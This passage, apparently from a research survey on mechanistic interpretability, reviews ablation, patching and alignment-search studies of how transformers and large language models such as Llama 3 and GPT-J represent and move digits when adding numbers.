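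The MLP then has to combine these results. Quirke and Barez suggest that it works like a lookup table with 60 entries. The sum at the current place, ignoring tens, has ten possible values. The place to its right either produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither. The next place to the right either produces a carry or doesn't, which gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez did not test this explanation.

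On sums without carries, replacing the output of the head that attends to the current place with its average raised the model's loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This is about as close as any published result comes to identifying a single head that moves the digits a calculation needs.

This still isn't quite a digit head, because it only moves information that the digit tokens already carry, and it moves two digits at once. If it attends equally to the 4 and the 7, it writes the average of two vectors, and another part of the model must turn that average into a digit of the answer. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found similar attention patterns in other small addition models and makes the same point. Adding the vectors gives different results for 2 + 1 and 3 + 0, even though both equal 3, and the rest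 of the model has to correct for this.

Quirke and Barez also predicted from their analysis that the model would do badly when a carry has to pass through several places, and it did. For example, 445 + 555 = 1000, while 444 + 555 = 999, so the correct thousands digit is 1 in the first sum and 0 in the second. When the model computes that digit, its heads attend to the pairs (0, 0), (4, 5) and (4, 5) in both sums. They don't attend to the units pair, which is the only one that differs.

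They also trained versions with two and four heads. All of them learned the task, but they divided the work differently.

| Number of heads | What the heads attend to | How Quirke and Barez interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One head attends to several digit pairs | Several tasks share one head |
| 3 | Each head attends to a different pair | One task per head |
| 4 | Two heads attend to the same pair | Two heads split one task |

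So the clear division of labour in the three-head model is partly a result of having three heads. Quirke and Barez reasonably chose that version for their main analysis because its attention patterns were the easiest to interpret, but this makes their clearest example a selected one. There is less evidence on the other versions, and most of it comes from attention patterns. In the four-head model, removing either of the two overlapping heads increased the loss, so the model uses both. But the attention patterns don't show whether each head writes a full copy of the same information or only part of it.

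The number of layers also matters. Kruthoff's main models have two layers with two heads each and add three-digit numbers. The first layer mostly adds the digits at each place. The more important head in the second layer helps determine where a carry is needed, so Kruthoff calls it the decision head. Without it, the models still added 1 wherever a carry was due, but they also added 1 to many digits that needed no carry. In sums without any carries, they wrongly added 1 to 48% of the hundreds digits and 69% of the tens digits, on average over six training runs that differed a lot.

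The final MLP then adds the carried 1. When Kruthoff removed this MLP, the models got the hundreds digit right in only 14% of the sums where just the tens produced a carry, and in the other 86% the digit was too low by 1. So the most specialised head in these models mainly helps determine whether there is a carry, and it doesn't encode which of ten digits is present.

### Counting with redundant heads

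*Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025) examines whether heads do the same job or different parts of it. The model reads a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, reports whether there are more 1s than 0s, and then outputs a token that marks the end. The digits are arbitrary symbols, so the task tests only how the model compares counts. The model has one attention layer, no MLP and 16 heads, each with only two dimensions.

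A single head can do the counting. Suppose it attends equally to every 0 and 1 and ignores the 2s. If $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the vectors that it writes for the two symbols, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are their counts, then its output is approximately

$$\frac{n_0 v_0 + n_1 v_1}{n_0 + n_1}$$

This is a point on the line between $v_0$ and $v_1$, and it is closer to $v_1$ exactly when there are more 1s than 0s. Zsámboki and colleagues set the weights by hand for a model that solves the whole task with a single one-dimensional head.

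The model with 16 heads learned a more redundant solution. Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to each head's output and called its accuracy on test strings the *separation accuracy*. About half of the heads scored above 98%, while around 40% were close to chance, typically because they attended too much to the 2s or gave far more attention to one of the other symbols. Three or four heads together were usually enough for nearly perfect separation. Zsámboki and colleagues call this a pseudo-ensemble because many heads solve the same problem separately.

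The results are very different with the model's own output weights. Zsámboki and colleagues measured what they call *learned accuracy* by setting all heads outside a chosen group to zero and letting the model answer as usual. All but one of the single heads scored 50%, which is chance, and the model needed all 16 for perfect accuracy. This is because most heads lean heavily towards one of the two answers whatever the input, and these biases balance only when the model combines all the heads. The biases help the model output the end token at the right moment, so it needs the heads together more for ending the sequence than for counting.

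This complicates the distinction between full copies and parts, because a probe finds a full copy of the answer in many heads, yet the model can't use any of those copies alone. Setting the other heads to zero probably exaggerates the problem, since it removes their biases along with their information about the counts. Replacing their outputs with averages would keep the biases, and a good head would then probably do much better than chance. Zsámboki and colleagues also used a third measure, which ignores constant biases. Its results were close to the separation accuracy for groups of heads, which supports this explanation.

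Training also often fails to find a solution that a head can represent. With 32-dimensional token embeddings, 17 of 100 models with a single one-dimensional head learned to separate the strings perfectly. With one-dimensional embeddings, none of 650 did, even though the handmade solution is this size. With two-dimensional embeddings, 1.7% of heads trained alone separated the strings perfectly, compared with 0.2% of heads trained in groups of 64.

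### From small models to large ones

The addition models show that a head can do several jobs, one job or part of one on the same task, depending on how many heads the model has. It's less clear which to expect in a large language model. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, enough for several to share a task. But it also has far more tasks than heads, so the same head should end up handling several tasks. Both probably happen at once, a possibility that researchers call attention superposition.

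There is some evidence in real language models that one head can implement several relations and that several heads can share the same one. Elhelo and Geva found that single heads tend to implement more relations in smaller models, much like in the two-head addition model. In Llama 3.1, where groups of heads share their keys and values, heads in the same group often implement the same or similar relations, though the shared weights may explain this better than a division of labour does.

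The particular mechanisms are less likely to carry over. In the small addition models, the thousands digit is always at the same position, so a head can locate it by position alone. In ordinary text, numbers vary in length and can appear anywhere. Llama 3 also has a single token for 47, so no head can attend to the 4 without attending to the 7. Any separation of the two digits has to come from what the head reads and writes. Kruthoff looked for the same division of labour in three 7-billion-parameter language models and found only suggestive evidence of it.

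## Removing heads to see which ones digit tasks need

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, too many to study by hand, so researchers often start by removing heads to see which removals hurt performance on a task, then study what those heads do. It is hard to find a task that depends on digits and little else, and so far nobody has screened heads on such a task.

### Finding heads by removing them at random

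The obvious search removes one head, tests the model, restores the head and moves on to the next. Building a set of five heads this way, with a full pass for each one, takes 5,120 tests of Llama 3.1 8B. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, needed only 100 or 200 tests per search, because each test zeroes many heads at once. They then estimate the effect of each head with a regression:

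$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\,\big\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the model's scores in the $M$ tests, and $\beta_0$ is the score of the intact model. The entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ is removed in test $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $x_j$ is the change in score from removing head $j$. This is a Lasso regression, in which the last term penalises the total size of the effects and so pushes most of them to exactly zero.

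A hundred tests can't determine 1,024 unknown effects without further assumptions. Bair and colleagues assume sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for a given task. In their search for maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B, each test removed about 20 heads, so each head was missing from about two tests. If removing one head lowers the score by 28 points, the scores in both of those tests should drop by about that much. The two tests will usually have no other removed head in common, so that head is the simplest explanation. But if removing any one of hundreds of heads lowered the score by only a fraction of a point, scores would drop by about the same amount in every test, and the regression couldn't separate the heads' effects.

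They also assume additivity, meaning that removing several heads together does about as much damage as the sum of removing each one separately. The regression treats any departure from this as noise. This is a reasonable shortcut for finding important heads quickly, but a problem for deciding between one head and many. With the settings above, any given pair of heads is removed together in only about one search in 25, so if two heads each carried a full copy of a digit, both would probably appear unimportant.

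The heads that the method does find have large effects. Bair and colleagues used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to find the heads, then tested on the full set. Removing five heads reduced the score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 82.6% to 22.1%. The other five models lost between 23 and 41 percentage points. Average scores on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, compared with 41 for the selected heads. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages, rather than zeros, lowered it by a similar 36 points.

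Even within these sets of five, removing one or two heads causes most of the damage. In one run on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the first head lowered the score by 28 points, and removing the next four lowered it by another 20. Two heads, L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16, counting both from zero) and L15H13, together account for 35 points. The rest of the list is much less reliable. With 100 tests, the method found on average only a third of the top five heads identified by testing every head separately, and with 300 tests it found about half.

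The two leading heads appear to be in the same two layers where Baeumel and colleagues saw the operands arrive at the end of the prompt. Bair and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which L16H21 mostly attends to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. So this model may have something like one main head per operand. But this concerns fetching whole numbers, and doesn't show how the digits of 47 are arranged in each head's output.

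Bair and colleagues describe their heads as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, the model did badly when they kept the task-specific heads and zeroed most of the others. Almost any small set of heads would probably fail this test, since zeroing the others also removes their general contribution. The result rules out a self-contained maths circuit of five heads, but a few heads could still carry all of the digit information while others do general work.

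A head that maths tasks need may also be needed for other tasks. Removing L1H29 lowers Llama 3.1 8B's maths score by 81 points, about twice the drop that removing the five maths heads causes on GSM8K. But it also lowers the coding score by 63 points and makes the model repeat itself, so Bair and colleagues class L1H29 as a *universal head* and exclude it from the maths results.

They also conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, but this depends on how the loss is measured, because larger models usually have higher scores to begin with and so more points to lose. Relative to the original score, removing five heads lowers Llama's GSM8K score by 69% in the 1B version, 62% in the 3B version and 52% in the 8B version, which would mean that the smaller models localise more strongly.

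### A screen with questions about digits

GSM8K tests reading, planning and multi-step reasoning as well as arithmetic. *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer* (Quirke, 2026) used much simpler prompts, including a set of 25 about digits that ask whether a number is odd or even, or prime or composite. It also used similar sets for arithmetic, comparisons, dates and clock times, plus factual questions as a control. It tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

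These prompts test properties of numbers rather than digit identity. To label 47 as odd, a model must distinguish odd last digits from even ones, but it doesn't have to identify the 7. Testing whether a number is prime requires more information, but that information need not single out any particular digit. The answers are also words, so a head could matter because it helps the model process the question or write "composite", even if it carries no information about digits.

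Quirke zeroed one head at a time, at every token position, and measured the damage as the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. The unit is the nat. A fall of 0.545 nats multiplies the probability by $e^{-0.545}$, or about 0.58. Each head then gets a selectivity score for the target set of prompts:

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

$\Delta_f(h)$ is the damage to prompts of type $f$ from removing head $h$. In Llama, for example, removing head L28H19 does 0.177 nats of damage to the digit prompts and at most 0.007 to any other type, so its selectivity is 0.170. Quirke ranked the heads by selectivity and removed the top five together.

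The table compares the damage from removing each head separately with the damage from removing all five at once. I added the sums and percentages, and a row for arithmetic in Qwen.

| Model and prompts | Each head alone (nats) | Sum | All five together | Joint damage as share of sum | Largest single head as share of joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, digits | 0.154, 0.071, 0.033, 0.007, 0.021 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 85% | 64% |
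| Llama, digits | 0.177, 0.137, 0.119, 0.103, 0.095 | 0.631 | 0.545 | 86% | 32% |
| Mistral, digits | 0.150, 0.162, 0.107, 0.124, 0.175 | 0.718 | 0.543 | 76% | 32% |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.258, 0.041, 0.049, 0.024, 0.013 | 0.385 | 0.364 | 95% | 71% |

If digit tasks depended on a single head, removing it alone should do about as much damage as removing all five. In Llama and Mistral, the largest single effect is only a third of the joint effect, and the five heads have fairly similar effects. In Qwen, however, removing L22H1 alone causes 64% of the joint damage, and L23H13 accounts for most of the rest. The other three heads have selectivity scores of 0.004 or less, so they contribute little.

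Mistral's set is also less specific than Llama's. Removing it worsens performance on another type of prompt by up to 0.240 nats, compared with 0.014 for Llama's set. The head with the largest effect, L0H27, is in the first layer. It ranks only fifth for selectivity because removing it also does a lot of damage on other types of prompt.

In all three models, removing the heads together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. For Llama, the difference is 0.086 nats, or 14% of the sum. The heads may carry overlapping copies of the same information, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that some heads depend on others. The Llama set includes a head in layer 0 and another in layer 28, and if the later head uses what the earlier one wrote, removing either disrupts the same computation, so the sum counts that damage twice. The other is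 that damage can level off. On a question with two possible answers, a model that loses all the relevant information should still give the correct answer a probability of about one half, which is only 0.69 nats below certainty. With 25 prompts, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

The opposite pattern, where removing heads together does more damage than the sum of their separate removals, would suggest that the heads back each other up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a task where GPT-2 Small has to name the right person in a sentence, removing the main heads and their known backups together does 1.9 times the summed damage of the separate removals. This pattern does not appear for digits, but Quirke's selection was unlikely to reveal it, because a dormant backup does no damage when removed alone and so would never make the top five.

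The number five is also arbitrary. Quirke found that removing the selected sets was clearly more damaging than removing random ones. But for several of the Llama and Mistral sets, many other heads also had small positive effects. The single-head effects in Llama decline so gradually, from 0.177 to 0.095, that the sixth head may be nearly as important as the fifth.

A search that removed heads at random, much like Bair and colleagues' method, recovered L28H19 for Llama's digit prompts but not all of the top five heads. We would expect this if the other heads' effects are real but too small to stand out.

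The effect on the model's answers is modest. Removing all five heads from Llama turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 7.5% of digit prompts, compared with at most 2.5% for other prompt types. So the heads matter more for digit prompts than for others, but Llama can answer most digit prompts without any of the five. Either the rest of the model has enough information about the number, or these heads mostly affect how confidently the model states an answer it has already reached.

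### What the five heads in Llama do

A head that matters could be doing almost anything, so Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence about it, which are easy to run together:

- Removing the head damages the target task more than other tasks.
- A linear classifier can read the relevant information from the head's output.
- Restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
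- Moving the head's output into a different prompt changes the answer in the predicted way.

Only the last of these would show that the head carries something the model can reuse in a new context.

L28H19 does well on the second test. A simple classifier used its output to identify, with 92% accuracy, which of four properties (odd, even, prime or composite) a prompt was about. Accuracy was 84% for L15H0, the leading Mistral head. This doesn't show that L28H19 represents individual digits, because the classifier never had to distinguish 3 from 7, which are both odd and both prime. The four labels are also the possible answers, so the classifier may have been detecting the word the model was about to write. And decoding is easy in general. Quirke found that the outputs of random heads from the same layers separated the types of prompt at least as well as those of the selected heads.

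The third test shows when each head matters. Quirke zeroed a head at every position, then restored its original output either at the prompt's tokens or at the positions where the model produces the answer. The table gives the share of the damage that each restoration repaired in Llama.

| Removed | Restored in the prompt | Restored at the answer |
|---|---|---|
| L28H19 | 1% | 103% |
| L0H5 | 100% | −2% |
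| L14H12 | 10% | 119% |
| All five heads | 36% | 82% |

L0H5 contributes while the model is processing the prompt, and L28H19 and L14H12 contribute while it is answering. Restoring L28H19 only at positions after the first token of the answer repaired the most damage, which suggests that the head helps to complete an answer more than to choose it. Another of the five, L11H23, has a mixed role, and restoring it in the second half of the prompt repaired 74% of the damage.

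So these five heads do different jobs. The damage from removing them adds up to about the same total as it would if each wrote part of a digit, but they act at different positions and in layers as far apart as 0 and 28. The heads cooperate in the loose sense that the task needs all of them, but this isn't evidence that they jointly build one representation of a digit.

For the fourth test, Quirke took the five heads' outputs from the second half of one prompt and inserted them into a second prompt about a different property. If the heads carried the requested property, the model should have answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 0.16 nats, which makes it about 17% more likely, but only 1.3% of the top answers changed. Moving L0H5 alone had almost no effect (0.001 nats), although it was the clearest example of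 a head that works on the prompt. Moving L11H23 shifted the log-probability in the wrong direction.

Quirke compared transfers like these with several controls. In one, both prompts ask for the same thing in different surface forms. In another, they ask for different things but have the same answer. A third inserts a prompt's own activations back into it to check that the procedure does no harm. These controls matter most when a transfer seems to work. With clock times in Qwen, moving one head's output raised the log-probability of the expected answer by 1.21 nats, but the control with the same type of calculation raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context from the other prompt. For Llama's digit prompts, the control with the same property had almost no effect, so the 0.16 nats may reflect something specific to the property, though the effect was too weak to change the answers.

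A failed transfer would be stronger evidence if the same test had succeeded on a known case, but the results there are mixed. In Qwen, Quirke inserted a direction known to represent a comparison task, and success rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to do the opposite, inserting the same direction never changed the outcome. The digit prompts do specify the task, so they resemble the second, harder case.

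Quirke also trained three small models to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of them, an inserted state overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. The other two models had no strong state of this kind to move, so they could not be used to test the method. The successful test involved the residual stream rather than a single head. Llama may therefore still represent the requested property in a form that can be moved, but in MLPs, in other heads or across a larger group of heads.

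The test doesn't settle whether a single head handles digit identity, because it changes which property the prompt asks about. A test for a digit head would keep the question the same and change the number, for example from 47 to 42.

### Why arithmetic gives a different picture

Of the heads in this screen, L23H12 in Qwen looks most like a single head for digits. On arithmetic, removing it does 0.258 nats of damage, compared with 0.364 for removing all five heads in its set. Removing the other four while keeping L23H12 doesn't increase the number of wrong answers.

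But restoring L23H12 at the answer positions repairs all of the damage, while restoring it in the prompt repairs only 2%. The head also isn't specific to arithmetic when judged by whole answers. Removing it made 11 of 120 arithmetic answers wrong (9.2%), while the damage to other types of prompt, mostly clock times, was as high as 10%. Quirke interprets the head as supporting whichever answer the model is about to give, which would make it relevant to writing a computed digit, not to reading or moving the operands' digits.

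Not every model has one leading head. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top five arithmetic heads does between 0.032 and 0.042 nats of damage per head and 0.166 in total, so the damage is small and evenly spread. This seems to conflict with Bair and colleagues' finding that removing two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, does most of the damage in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither head is in Quirke's arithmetic set. The model versions differ slightly and the benchmarks are different, but I think the selectivity formula explains a good part of the conflict. L16H21 does appear in Quirke's results, as the top head for clock times.

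The formula subtracts the damage that removing a head does to the most affected other type of prompt. A head can therefore have a positive score only for the type that its removal damages most. A head that fetches numbers for both arithmetic and clock times will rank highly for only one of them. Quirke notes that no head appears in the top five for more than one type of prompt and takes this as evidence against a simple account in which the tasks share heads, but the formula guarantees this result when all the selected heads have positive scores, as they do here.

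This is a serious limitation for the question here. A real digit head would presumably help with sums, times, dates and parity, so removing it would damage performance on all of them. Its selectivity would then be close to zero or negative for most or all of these tasks. A better way to look for one would be to group all the tasks that need digits and compare them with tasks that don't.

### Searches that find many heads

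Other methods give much less sparse results. In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), Nam, Conklin and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then trained the gates so that the model predicted text from a task as well as possible. They did this once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. A head whose gate stays open even under pressure to close is probably helping with the task.

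In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 53% of heads helped with mathematical reasoning by this measure, compared with 26% for syntax and 27% for common-sense questions. The maths data consists of full worked solutions, so these heads also handle English, formatting and the order of the steps. The 53% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many heads carry digits.

The findings that half of all heads help and that only a handful do conflict less than they seem to, because a few heads can have very large effects while hundreds of others each help a little. The Lasso sets most small effects to zero, so it will return a short list whether or not many others help slightly. Gating can detect small contributions, but the set of helpful heads varied between training runs. In the 8B model, 75% of heads helped with maths in at least one of ten runs, but only 25% did so in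 all of them. Nam and colleagues conclude that several different sets of heads can be enough for a task, and that whether a head helps depends on which others are active. If so, a ranking of individual heads depends partly on chance in the search.

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for small sets of heads that are enough for Gemma-9B to do a task. They compared judging grammar, judging short word problems and judging whether equations such as 1338 + 88 = 1426 are correct. The equation task showed "the most distributed pattern", with heads from across the whole network. But a few heads, which they call super-heads, appeared in almost all of the 20 trials for this task, while many others varied between trials.

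The method may also partly explain why the heads are spread across layers. Each trial first selects the quarter of layers whose removal does the most damage, then searches for heads only within those. Because a single trial can find heads in at most a quarter of the layers, the wide spread must come at least partly from different trials selecting different layers. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge the variation and suggest that several equivalent sets of heads may exist.

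Their standard for "enough" is also low. A classifier reading the final layer separated true equations from false ones with 99% accuracy, which fell to 55% without the critical layers. A set of heads qualified if any ten of them recovered a quarter of that loss, which means reaching about 66% when guessing gives 50%. The false equations had results that were half or one and a half times the correct value, such as 1338 + 88 = 2139, so a model could reject most of them from their rough size without getting any digit of the answer right.

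## Tracing digits through an addition

Removing a head can show that a task depends on it, but not what information the head carries. Activation patching, which gives more information, involves changing one number in a sum, then restoring components' original outputs to see which ones bring back the original answer. In 47 + 38 = 85, this can distinguish components that carry the 8 copied from 38 from those that carry the 8 computed for 85.

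### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced addition through GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021, and ran some of the same tests on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J has a single token for every number up to 361, so it has to produce each answer in one step. It got 80.5% of the sums right.

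They model the residual stream at a number's own token as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top,\qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]$$

$B(a)$ has nine entries: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four periods. The matrix $C$, which comes from a regression, gives each entry its own direction in activation space. A curve that circles while it rises along a line is a helix, and this is a generalised helix in which four circles share one line. (The period-2 circle is really just two points, even and odd, because its sine is zero for every whole number.)

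On the period-10 circle, 47 lies at 252°, where a circular probe for the units digit would also place a 7. The tens digit follows from the period-100 circle, where 47 lies at 169.2°, and from the linear term. It has no circle of its own here, unlike in Levy and Geva's description.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in a sum, then replaced the activation at that number's token with the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Restoring the full original activation raised it by 8.34, and restoring only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect. So the helix captures most of the information GPT-J uses from a number when it adds. It doesn't capture everything about numbers, since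 the nine main directions did better than the helix for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

A straight line would be a simpler way to represent numbers, but it requires great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line closely to GPT-J's number representations ($R^2$ = 0.997) and added numbers along it. For answers up to 100, fewer than 20% of the sums were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

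### How GPT-J adds

The Clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles on circles. For 47 + 38, the angles on the period-10 circle are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for 5. On the period-100 circle, 169.2° + 136.8° = 306°, the angle for 85. This sum includes the carry without a separate step, but 84 and 85 are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so the circles with shorter periods help identify the exact answer.

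The model stores cosines and sines rather than angles, so it needs something like

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Each term multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. A head with fixed attention weights can only add these quantities, so the multiplication has to happen elsewhere.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a small set of heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with help from a few heads, convert it into a logit for the answer.

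Kantamneni and Tegmark patched each of GPT-J's 448 heads at the last token and ranked them by effect. Patching the top 17 together had 80% of the effect of patching all 448, and patching the top 20 had 83.9%. They sorted these 20 heads by what each writes and how directly each affects the output.

| Main role | Number of heads | Layers | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the operands to the last token | 11 | 9–14, and two in layers 16 and 18 | The two operands |
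| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | The operands and the last token |
| Write the answer | 5 | 24–26, and one in layer 19 | The last token |

Restricting each of the 20 heads to its assigned role preserved almost 80% of their joint effect. Without a mixed category, the figure was 70%.

The patching supplied correct outputs for 20 heads while the other heads still processed the wrong number. It didn't remove those other heads, so these counts don't mean that GPT-J could add with only 20. But if one head carried all the information about the operands, the list of heads should have been much shorter.

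It's less clear whether the 11 operand heads carry full copies of a number or different parts of it. The helix fits their outputs well, but the regression can give some periods almost no weight. The helix could therefore be a good fit for both a head that carries only the units digit and one that carries only the approximate size.

MLPs matter more than heads for the final answer. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs produced 95% of the effect of patching all of them. GPT-J could complete 80% of the prompts when all but about 1% of the neurons were replaced with averages.

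Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric identity inside the MLPs, so this account still lacks the exact multiplication step. They note that small transformers can do modular addition with a different algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix of the sum had a weaker effect at the last token than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama partly uses other methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

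When GPT-J gave a wrong numerical answer, it usually got the units digit right and missed the tens digit by one. Of these answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step, in which numbers 10 away from the answer also receive high logits. Forgotten carries seem a less likely cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units produced a carry.

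### One head per operand in Llama 3

In Llama 3 8B, layers 15 and 16 bring the operands to the last token, which leaves 64 candidate heads. Mamidanna and colleagues narrowed these down by repeatedly removing the head whose absence did the least damage. They used a stripped-down version of the model in which only these two layers can move number-specific information to the last token. For sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, accuracy was still 95.5% after they removed 59 of the 64 heads.

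| Heads left in layers 15 and 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| L15H31, L16H1, L15H13, L15H3, L16H21 | 95.5% |
| L16H1, L15H13, L15H3, L16H21 | 93.0% |
| L15H13, L15H3, L16H21 | 64.5% |
| L15H3, L16H21 | 8.5% |
| L16H21 | 1.5% |
| None | 0.5% |

L16H21 attends to the first number and L15H13 to the second, as in the two-number sums that Nikankin and colleagues analysed. L15H3 attends to the third. With just these three heads, the model still got 64.5% of the sums right. It could hardly do this if each head carried only one digit of its number, so a single head can apparently move a whole two-digit number well enough for exact addition.

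This is probably the best evidence for a single carrier in a large language model, but it supports one head per *operand* rather than one head for digits. Each head seems to carry a number's tens and units digits together. One head per operand isn't quite enough, since adding L16H1 raises accuracy from 64.5% to 93.0%. For sums of the form A + B − C, the model needed eight heads to reach 95%, including all four from the 93.0% row.

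The search could also have missed some redundancy. It removes heads in a fixed order, so a head removed early might have been able to replace one of the final three. The stripped-down model may also lack other routes that the full model uses, although the key heads had very similar attention patterns in both.

GPT-J seems to spread this work across more layers. Mamidanna and colleagues had to leave eight layers open for it (9 to 16), which fits well with where Kantamneni and Tegmark found the operand heads. Even then, the stripped-down GPT-J solved only 65% of the two-number additions that the full model gets right.

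### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole activation moves everything in it, including information unrelated to the number. *Distributed alignment search* looks for the smallest part of the activation that is enough to transfer the number. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because a model may spread a quantity over many neurons, so that no single neuron or separate group of neurons corresponds to it.

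The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which quantities the model uses, such as the first number, the second number and their sum. Suppose the original prompt is 42 + 38 and a second, counterfactual prompt is 47 + 21. If some subspace of the activation represents the first number, copying that subspace from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from 80 to 47 + 38 = 85. The patched activation is

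$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the activations from the original and counterfactual prompts. $R$ has $k$ orthonormal columns that span the subspace, so $R^\top h$ gives the $k$ coordinates of $h$ in that subspace. The formula swaps those coordinates and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts $R$ to minimise the cross-entropy between the patched model's output and the answer the hypothesis predicts, here 85. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new prompt pairs for which the patched model gives exactly the predicted answer.

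A high score shows that the subspace has the predicted effect, which is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. But when researchers apply the method to the residual stream, it doesn't show which heads wrote the information, and a probe doesn't either. They can also apply the method to the outputs of several heads at once.

### The addition module in layer 18

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to study Llama 3.1 8B. They compared additions of numbers from 1 to 100 with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month is six months after August. For each task, they looked for subspaces of at most 16 dimensions at the last token. The table shows the interchange intervention accuracy around the MLP in layer 18.

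| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number added, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the calendar and clock tasks, the last position contains both inputs just before this MLP, in forms that can be changed separately. The result appears just after the MLP. In the months task, accuracy for the starting month also drops by about 80 points from before the MLP to after it.

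The evidence that the operands arrive as two separate numbers is weaker for plain addition than for months, because neither operand exceeds 64%. Feucht and colleagues think the model has already partly combined the operands by this point. Sixteen dimensions may also be too few, since larger subspaces usually did better.

The tasks seem to share one mechanism. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to output February, the month that corresponds to 14. When they patched "six months after August" into an addition, Llama tended to output 14. Sometimes it output 114, which has the right tens and units digits but an extra hundred. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in the months task because the sums never get that large.

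#### The 28 neurons

Each neuron in an MLP writes along a fixed direction $d_i$. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of that direction lies in the subspace for the result:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top d_i \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

For addition, 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP scored above 0.4, a threshold chosen by eye. They make up only 0.2% of the MLP's neurons but account for most of its contribution to addition.

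| Change to the layer-18 MLP | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 24.1% |
| Set all the other neurons to zero | 86.4% |
| Reverse the sign of the 28 neurons | 3.0% |

All the attention heads and the MLPs in the other layers still work normally in the 86.4% result, so it doesn't mean that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. And since 24% of answers stay correct without those neurons, the model must have some other way to get sums right.

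The neurons form clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, the neurons in each cluster fire with that cluster's period and write to the circle with the same period. Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "four hours after 18:00", which requires computing 18 + 4 = 22.

| Period | Remainder and angle for 18 | Remainder and angle for 4 | Sum of the angles | Remainder for the answer |
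|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, at 0° | 0, at 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 3, at 216° | 4, at 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 8, at 288° | 4, at 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2 |

No single neuron computes a whole row for every sum. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its own direction, with a length that depends on how strongly it fires, and the arrows in a cluster add up to one at roughly the correct angle. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two parity neurons, probability moved to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, such as 23 when the sum is 22.

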